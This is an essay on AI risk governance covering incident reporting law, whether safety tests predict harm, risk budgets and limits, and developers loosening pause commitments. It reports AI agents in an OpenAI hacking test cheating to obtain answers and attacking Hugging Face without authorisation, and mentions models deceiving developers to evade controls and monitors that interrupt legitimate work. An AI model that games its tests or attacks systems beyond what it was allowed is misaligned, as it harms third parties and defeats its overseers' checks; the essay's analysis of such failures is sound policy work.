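AI developers must report some incidents but have much less protection when they do. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests but doesn't excuse a developer from penalties for what it reports.

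Its definition also leaves out many near misses. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer may have to report an incident only if the model deceived it to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July break-in qualified. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the law may not cover a model used only inside the company, like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in.

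Suppose reporting a near miss would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would discover a concealed one 10% of the time. A developer that cares only about money will conceal it unless discovery would cost more than $500 million. Regulators can make concealment less attractive by punishing it more heavily, finding more hidden incidents, or reducing the cost of reporting.

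OpenAI's hacking test had a similar flaw. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined its scoring, according to Financiarul. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. A developer that faces the same penalty for reporting an incident as for hiding one has much the same incentive to hide it.

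Aviation's near-miss reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made the report. With only five developers, readers could easily guess which one had a particular accident. Protection would probably work better for individual employees, who could report a near miss to an outside body without going through their managers. Regulators could be more lenient with companies over near misses they report promptly, but not with a developer that had seen the same failure before and carried on.

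### Do safety tests predict harm?

Developers use test results more than any other substitute measure. Some are from refusal tests, which measure how often a model declines dangerous requests, and others are from the capability tests that safety frameworks rely on. Developers can run both kinds of test before release and repeat them on each new model.

In the July break-in, the agents' test scores revealed nothing about their ability to break into a real company or their tendency to try. OpenAI reports that no model had ever correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader also checked their method, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack earned them no extra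 points.

Refusal tests would have been little help either, since no user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They are more relevant to misuse, but a high average refusal rate can still mislead. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming that each attempt is independent. The real risk may be higher because attackers learn from each refusal, or lower because one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon.

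Some failures also appear only after release. OpenAI researchers write that "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise once models are exposed to the full range of real use, and they propose checking users' reactions for signs that a model has done something wrong. This could find many ordinary faults, but it seems less likely to expose a terrorist's successful use of a model, because that user would be satisfied with the answer.

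To find out whether a test predicts harm, researchers would need to record its results before each model's release and compare them with what the model later did. They could do this for escapes and smaller breaches, adjusting for how much people used each model and how closely the developer monitored it. OpenAI has made a start by running one of its automated review systems on records of the July attack, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew that those records contained an attack. A harder trial would fix the system's settings in advance, run it on new records before anyone knows which runs went wrong, and later count how many incidents it caught and how many false alarms it raised.

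## Risk budgets set in advance

A risk budget starts with a total amount of risk for the year, and the developer has to fit everything it does within that amount. A developer can't calculate its total risk by adding its refusal rate to its count of escapes.

In Campos and colleagues' version, the developer divides its risk budget among the capabilities it wants to improve, taking account of expert advice, the expected benefits and its own strategy. It then turns each share into two thresholds that engineers can check. The first is for a key risk indicator, which measures danger, such as a score on a hacking test. The second is for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around them. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they can't, the developer must pause development.

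A developer that has chosen a budget and a danger score has no free choice about the safeguards. Suppose ten criminal groups a year would try to use a model for a very damaging attack. Roughly,

yearly risk = number of groups × chance that each succeeds × share of groups the safeguards miss

If each group has a 1% chance of success, the risk without safeguards is about 10% a year, and the safeguards must stop nine groups in ten to bring it down to 1%. If a better model raises each group's chance to 3%, the safeguards must stop about 97% of the groups. A developer that can't build such safeguards must keep the model less capable to stay within its budget. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position with the most serious risks, because so few safeguards exist.

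### A rule that is hard to write

The earlier fictional example from Campos and colleagues shows how much such a rule must specify. A model that "reaches 60% on Cybench" needs "cyber security level 3" in order "to keep the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". The limit is presumably meant for losses of $500 million or more, although the wording literally covers only smaller ones.

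Other gaps remain after that correction. The security level comes from a RAND report on protecting models from theft, so it would not stop a paying customer from misusing the released model. It is also unclear whether the example's 1% covers one model or everything the developer does. If it covers one model, a developer with four such models could run a risk of about 4% a year and still follow the rule.

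The period a risk budget covers also matters. A risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Campos and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that limit would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack.

### Sharing 1% a decade among five developers

Suppose society accepts a 1% chance per decade that AI causes a catastrophe that kills ten thousand people, and five developers share that budget equally. The industry's budget is then about 0.1% a year, and each developer's share is about 0.02%. Developer A, the careful one, has a yearly risk of 0.1%, which would use up the whole industry's budget. Developer B's risk is 250 times its share.

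A developer that could meet this budget might spend it as follows, in chances per million:

| Activity | January plan | Plan with a fifth release |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 20 | 20 |
| Internal use and testing | 80 | 55 |
| Releases, at 25 each | 100 | 125 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

To add a fifth release, the developer has to reduce risk elsewhere by 25 chances in a million, perhaps by isolating its internal tests better. A budget for releases alone would omit substantial risks from testing and training. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and Campos and colleagues warn that a developer could lose control of a model while still training it.

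Some releases also use up part of future risk budgets. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can't withdraw the model the following year, so it should count part of the risk against that year's budget too.

If each developer's catastrophes would have separate causes, the chance of a catastrophic year is roughly the sum of the five shares. If all five developers instead rely on the same flawed software and would fail together or not at all, the chance is only 0.02%, but that year would bring five catastrophes. Expected deaths are 10 a year in both cases. A shared cause can't raise the chance of at least one catastrophe above the sum of the shares, but it can make the worst year much deadlier.

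Shared causes distort the estimate for a single developer more. A developer usually has to multiply the chances that several safeguards fail to reach a figure as small as 0.02%. In the earlier example of escaped models, the true risk was ten times the estimate if two of the barriers always failed together. If all five developers underestimated their risk by that much, the industry would be running a risk of 1% a year while reporting 0.1%, and the chance of a catastrophe within the decade would be nearly 10%.

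Some risks might not appear in anyone's budget. An attacker could plan with one company's model and write malicious code with another's, and each company could reasonably say that its own model had added little.

### Who sets the total, and who divides it

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the total risk budget. Until that happens, they want developers to state their own figure, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. They would let the developer divide the total among capabilities, which makes sense because the developer knows most about what it plans to build. But someone also has to divide an industry-wide total among companies, each of which has reason to want a larger share.

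Equal shares are simple, but a company could double its share by splitting in two. If a sixth developer appeared, everyone else's share would have to fall from 0.02% to about 0.017%. Shares based on sales would favour companies that had already grown, possibly by taking more risk than their rivals.

A developer might also ask to carry unused risk forward. If it used none of its budget for four years, it could take a 0.1% risk in one launch in the fifth. The expected harm over the five years would be no greater than if it had used its share every year. However, the launch would probably involve a more capable model whose risk was harder to estimate. No one could confirm that the developer had left its earlier budget unused either, because four years without a catastrophe are consistent with almost any level of risk taken.

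Trading has the same weakness. In principle, it would let the developer with the most valuable use for extra risk buy allowance from one that could cut its own risk cheaply. Power stations can trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide because instruments in their chimneys measure the emissions. No instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer could underestimate its own risk and sell allowance it was actually using. Until outsiders can check the estimates, it seems better to forbid both trading and carrying over unused allowance.

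### Where the numbers come from

Most quantitative estimates start with a scenario that analysts break into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each would try, the chance that an attempt would succeed, and the damage if it did. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year.

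The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances at each step, because the attacker has to get through all of them. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, an attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. An expert who mistook 50% for 60% at every step, or the reverse, would be wrong by the same factor. Estimates of the number of attackers and the damage could introduce further error.

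Murray and colleagues connect the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events and test scores that lead to it. They can then enter a model's test score and see how the expected damage changes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends the same tool for setting limits on cyber risk. It argues that limits should be numerical even when the numbers are uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell when a developer is approaching a limit.

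Records can't supply most of the inputs, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues therefore approached 43 security experts, nine of whom agreed to take part, and asked them about one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert gave as many as 50 estimates. For each, they stated a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. (This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from one another without simply following the most confident person in the room.)

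The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. A few very bad possibilities pulled the average of the experts' total risk estimates above the middle half of the distribution. A developer that used a typical estimate, such as the median, would leave much of the risk from those possibilities out of its budget.

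The researchers also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined the estimates, the human experts' figure for how much AI increased the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

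The study used the simulated experts for all nine scenarios and found that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower than the baseline's. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The study shows that a team can build such models and find out where experts disagree, but it doesn't show that any of the totals is right.

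Ransomware is also a favourable case for estimating risk, because criminals have attacked many companies with it. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, is also meant to cover biological and other weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it has been tested mostly on cyberattacks. If an estimate of 0.02% a year could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.2%. The developer might have used anywhere from a tenth of its share to ten times that share.

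### Base rates and unimagined disasters

Analysts can also start from how often similar events have happened. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) sorts such comparisons into risks over 50 years, risks over ten years, and risks per event, such as the chance that a given invention causes a disaster. A 5% risk over 50 years converts easily into a budget of about 0.1% a year if it is spread evenly, but to convert a risk per invention, analysts must also estimate when the invention will arrive.

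Choosing which past events to compare against is harder than converting the units. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that no earlier events can be used to estimate its probability. The extinction of other species and accidents with mass deaths, for instance, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superhuman AI or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to a budget for extinction, but a weaker one to a budget for $500 million cyberattacks, which have much closer precedents.

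Both scenarios and base rates leave out disasters nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat this regularly to cover more of the possible disasters. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the expected yearly loss is the number of events per year times the average loss per event. A $100 billion disaster that happened on average once in a thousand years would therefore add $100 million to the expected yearly loss.

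Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters should help, because people who invent a vivid disaster may believe in it too easily. Writing out the steps of a frightening scenario can also lower its estimated risk, if it turns out to need many unlikely ones.

American insurers already do part of this job in the terrorism exercise mentioned earlier. One year, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, given the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of the explosive. They did not have to estimate the chance of such an attack. A risk budget needs both, and the chance is usually harder to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that their process can improve on estimates based only on past events, under certain assumptions about its costs. They have proposed the process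 for AI but have not shown that underwriters would get the probabilities right.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose monitoring a risk budget continuously while an AI system runs. They divide the budget among the system's datasets, hardware and models, each with its own maximum, so a safer dataset can't make up for a riskier model. Their monitor tracks the system's inputs and actions, compares them with its predictions, and infers which part is probably responsible for any mismatch. It can then restrict the system, for instance by changing its access to data or computing power.

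Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the monitor can't observe the true risks. They prove that the system can stay within its budget under stated assumptions, including that the monitor gives well-calibrated estimates of the chance of exceeding it. For a rare catastrophe, that assumption is the hardest to establish. Because their budget limits expected harm, which is an average, it can also hide a small chance of extreme harm.

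### Ratings in words

Mature industries usually tell decision makers the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all precautions. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former risk assessor at the oil company ExxonMobil, reports that no major AI developer had published anything like a concrete estimate of it, as far as the writer knew. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publishes these essays as their authors' own views.)

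Developers tend to describe risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies the model, uses the rating "very low", and its card for Opus 5.5 uses "low". If both ratings cover the same harm over the same period, the newer model sounds more dangerous, but a reader can't tell by how much. If "very low" meant 0.001% a year and "low" meant 0.01%, Opus 5 would use a twentieth of the developer's share in the earlier example and Opus 5.5 would use half. If the words meant 0.1% and 1%, Opus 5 would use the whole industry's budget and Opus 5.5 would exceed it tenfold. Anthropic might also have changed the word because it had learned more about the risk, not because the newer model was more dangerous.

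It is also unclear whether the risk is low compared with the risk from other developers' models, the benefits of the release, or the dangers people accept in ordinary life. None of these is a total from which anyone could subtract each release's risk. Five developers that each released four models a year could honestly rate the risk of every model "very low". If that meant 0.1% per model, the combined risk would be about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade.

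Small risks that a developer leaves out of its evaluations can add up in the same way. In its March 2025 policy, since rewritten, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no single threat left out of its evaluations posed a substantial risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that Anthropic made no such promise about all those threats combined. Twenty omitted threats at 0.001% each would use up a developer's entire 0.02% risk budget.

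When the evidence is thin, words can be less misleading than a number such as 0.013%, which implies more precision than anyone has. A developer could add a range to the words, such as "very low, meaning between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", so that readers see both the estimate and how uncertain it is.

### What a budget rewards

A risk budget can reward a precaution immediately. Suppose a developer has committed its whole budget of 200 chances in a million and wants to make another release that needs 25. Better isolation of its internal tests would cost $5 million and reduce its risk by 25 chances in a million. A board that judged only by the record would probably see the $5 million as wasted, but under the budget, spending it lets the developer make the release. The developer also has a reason to look for the cheapest risk reduction first, anywhere in the company.

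The developer could also avoid spending the $5 million by lowering its estimate. It could decide, without anyone lying, that its internal tests had only ever carried a risk of 55 in a million, not 80, and make the same release. In the ransomware study, replacing the human experts with simulated ones would sometimes have cut the estimated effect of AI by more than 90%, and a developer could defend that choice as faster and cheaper. It could also leave out a scenario, which would then add nothing to the total. Collman and colleagues think competition already pushes developers to play down their risks, and a budget would add to that pressure because a lower estimate would allow them to do more.

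Outside estimators would help, particularly if the developer couldn't choose them or decide which scenarios they considered. Regulators would also need a way to test whether the estimates were sound.

A budget can also encourage a developer to use all of it. If a developer has an estimated risk of 120 in a million and 80 left in its budget, the budget gives it no reason to spend $1 million on a fix that would cut its risk by another 80. The fix would save an average of 0.8 lives a year, which is well worth $1 million. A regulator could charge developers for each chance in a million they used, so that they always gained by using less, but the charge would give them another reason to underestimate their risk.

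### Whether anyone would believe the numbers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to publish risk figures, even though they expect the figures to be poorly justified. Developers could object that if they published figures low enough to justify their work, critics would simply call the figures wrong. The three reply that exposing the figures to criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them. They would accept even a rough guess about dangers nobody has foreseen, because a 20% chance of disaster warrants very different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

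The Space Shuttle's history supports setting risk budgets in advance. Because NASA's managers had put a number on the risk, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' number and work out what it implied. If both groups had called the risk "low", their disagreement might have stayed hidden. Murray and colleagues similarly defend publishing their uncertain results, arguing that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

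A risk estimate can be useful in debate even if it is too imprecise to justify letting a developer proceed. If estimates can be off by a factor of ten, nobody could show that a developer was within a budget of 0.02% a year. But a reasonably honest estimate would still show that B was over budget, because a tenfold underestimate of its 5% risk would be 0.5%, or 25 times its budget.

The first developer to publish a risk estimate might suffer because customers could mistake a candid company for a dangerous one. According to MIRI, several heads of AI companies have already stated or implied that the chance of disaster is high, but a company's official estimate for its own products might alarm customers more than an executive's opinion in an interview. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their estimates at the same time and in the same units. Collman and colleagues would also accept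 closed sessions if the auditors and regulators who attend can recognise a bad estimate and have the power to stop the work.

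## Limits fixed in advance

A developer that can't add up its risk for the year can still limit the risk of each decision. If B's board keeps its 0.5% ceiling on any release, a launch that the safety team puts at 0.7% breaks the rule on the day it happens. A regulator could punish the breach without waiting for a disaster.

The board has to set its risk limit before it hears the risk estimate. Executives who have announced a launch date and then hear an estimate of 0.7% have a strong incentive to judge it tolerable, and they would probably have judged 0.9% tolerable too. Koessler and colleagues include this kind of motivated reasoning among their arguments for risk limits. If a limit of 0.5% is already on record, the executives can still launch by raising it, but people who know the original limit will see them do so.

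### The arguments for and against

A limit also lets a developer compare different dangers on the same scale. A developer that picks its capability thresholds separately for each danger might accidentally accept a 1% chance of disaster from hacking and a 0.01% chance from biology, and then spend its safety money in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this mismatch, without any limit. Because a limit leaves the choice of safeguards open, a regulator doesn't have to prescribe today's methods for models nobody has built yet. But the regulator does have to check each company's estimate, perhaps by making its own.

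The main argument against fixed limits is that the risk estimates are poor, partly because developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might be planning an attack. Critics also compare AI to electricity, which has so many uses that its suppliers can't foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem when they decide which consequences a person is liable for. A regulator could likewise limit the rule to large harms from single events. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also difficult, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developers already do so implicitly whenever they release a model.

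A developer may be tempted to lower its estimate to meet a limit, just as it may be with a budget. If B's 0.7% were the product of the probabilities of five steps that a terrorist would have to complete, and the team lowered each probability by a tenth, the product would fall to 0.41% (0.7% × 0.9⁵). That is under the limit, and no single change would look dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a separate assessor. One might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. Neither could then tell whether a small adjustment would bring the total under the limit, though both could guess that their employer would prefer a lower estimate.

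Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. A developer that exceeded one might have to notify its board, run more tests or ask a regulator for permission. It might also keep a capability threshold that the risk estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust them. This flexibility is sensible when an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, but it weakens the limit, since executives who want to launch will usually find a reason to distrust the estimate. Requiring them to explain that reason in writing to someone who gains nothing from the launch would make the limit harder to evade.

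### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, the chance of any one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible faults of this kind and divided that rate equally among them. AI has no accident record on which to base such a calculation.

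British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If these figures were applied directly to AI, B would pass easily even though its expected loss is 500 deaths a year. Its victims could be anywhere in the world, so the risk is spread over eight billion people and comes to about 1 in 16 million a year for each of them.

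For this reason, regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Even A fails badly by that standard, because its yearly chance of killing ten times as many people is 1 in 1,000.

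That range is so wide that the choice of precedent nearly determines the answer. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country instead of weighing costs against benefits. Shipping is an exception, but its regulators borrowed their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Measuring by revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

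People who want a limit for AI sometimes cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues had wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the idea of such a probability because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible. It is therefore doubtful that anyone used the figure as a limit at the time. The figure is also less strict than it sounds, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives.

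Bethe's colleagues in the Compton story could settle their question with known physics, and aircraft engineers can combine measured failure rates for parts. But an AI developer that adopted a limit of one in a billion, or three in a million, would have no comparable way to show that it had met it.

### What a limit lets through

A limit can also give the wrong result when the estimates are perfect, if it treats all losses above a threshold as the same. Under a ceiling of 1% a year on the chance of losing more than $500 million, a project with a 1.1% chance of losing $510 million fails. A project with a 0.9% chance of losing $500 billion passes, although its expected loss is $4.5 billion, about 800 times that of the project that failed.

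Banks have long used limits of this kind, called "value at risk". In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), the economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro modelled how a rational investor would respond to one. The investor must keep the chance of a loss beyond a certain size below, say, 1%. Protection costs most for the very worst states of the market, when everyone else is short of money too. The investor therefore leaves those states unprotected, as the limit permits, and buys protection for moderately bad ones. This makes the worst losses larger than they would be without the limit. In an invented example, an investor who would have lost $15 million in a bad year and $40 million in a terrible one might lose $10 million and $55 million under the limit.

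A safety team could do the same without any cunning. If it has to bring the chance of a large loss down from 1.4% to 1%, the cheapest way may be to block a common kind of fraud that costs its victims a little over $500 million. Guarding the model against theft by a foreign intelligence service would cost far more and barely move the figure, even though the theft could be much more destructive. Staff who were working on theft might find themselves moved to fraud. (AI safeguards don't have market prices as Basak and Shapiro's protection does, so the size of the effect is anyone's guess.)

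Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected loss instead, so that the size of the loss counts. A related measure, the expected tail loss, is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. The project that passed has an expected tail loss of $450 billion, since nine-tenths of those cases bring a loss of $500 billion and the rest bring none. The project that failed has one of $510 million, so a cap of $1 billion would reverse both decisions. But the developer would then have to estimate how bad the worst cases could be, and it usually knows least about those. Setting several ceilings on probability might be more practical, such as 1% for losses over $500 million and 0.001% for losses over $100 billion.

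A developer can also loosen a limit by choosing what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. A developer that added a limit of the same size for each new danger it identified would raise its total permitted risk each time. The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month window would fit the business year but could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

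### Going below the limit

Once a developer is under its ceiling, the ceiling gives it no reason to become safer. British safety law addresses this with a rule that many industries elsewhere have adopted. When a risk falls between an upper limit, above which it is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which it is broadly acceptable, a company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The company can refuse a precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

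This duty would cover the earlier $1 million fix, which would save 0.8 lives a year on average but which the developer had no reason to make under a risk budget. If a regulator valued a life at $5 million, the fix would be worth $4 million a year, and the developer would have to make it. At the same valuation, B's six-month delay, which saved 490 lives on average, was worth $2.45 billion, so B could call it impracticable only if it cost a good deal more.

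Critics call the rule vague and say it can make companies too cautious and hold back innovation. An AI developer might also take too little care, because it knows its own costs best and can claim that any delay would lose it the market to a rival. The regulator would need to see the company's accounts as well as its risk estimate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI developers set capability thresholds rather than risk limits, so they can be judged by whether those thresholds have made them do anything they would have preferred not to do. Anthropic made the clearest early promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance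 of AI.

The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards known as ASL-3, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost to the company. But eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also loosened the policy so that its security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic said that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. That may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or loosening a limit so that it could meet it.

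In February 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew the general promise to pause, partly because the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic also cited a political climate that favoured growth over regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. According to a RAND report it quoted, security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

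Anthropic's other reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. An executive told *TIME* more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

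Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic thinks is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept an appendix on competitors.

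In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replied that Anthropic had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. But he appreciated the honesty and thought withdrawing a promise openly was better than quietly breaking it just before a release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

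His point is accurate, but it also counts against the old promise, because a company that can rewrite its limit is bound only for as long as it wants to be. Written limits are still of some use in judging a company, since everyone could see Anthropic withdraw this one and could ask why. The new policy adds other things to inspect, requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

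### Limits that depend on rivals

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors' actions. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. The wording of the companies' policies still supports much of the finding.

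*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces these clauses through successive policies. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had none. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause under which its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the clause in September but still described some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them.

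A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, the threshold excludes both models if two companies release equally dangerous ones, because an attacker could have used either. Williams and colleagues compare the general problem to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference.

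The companies' reasoning holds only if terrorists can already freely use an equally capable model, in which case guarding a second one may do little good. Even then, it assumes that the terrorists know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. It also assumes that a developer can judge its rival's safeguards from outside, though developers struggle to assess their own. For some dangers the argument fails. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, so the second model adds risk however careless the first developer was.

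OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the other developer slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop it, because a rival with the same clause could then compare itself with OpenAI's relaxed safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

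OpenAI also narrowed its framework in April 2025 by removing persuasion from the dangers it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the first version had set its critical level for persuasion at content that could persuade almost anyone to act. Dropping a category also removes its limit, so OpenAI's models can no longer breach the framework by becoming more persuasive.

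### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them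 into working attacks.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. During that time it tightened security, trained the model to refuse more requests, and added monitors that stop suspicious activity. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These precautions had a commercial drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

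The threshold evidently led OpenAI to make a public announcement, delay the release and restrict access before anyone had used Astra in a major attack. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which was the test for going ahead. An internal group of its leaders advises on which safeguards are enough.

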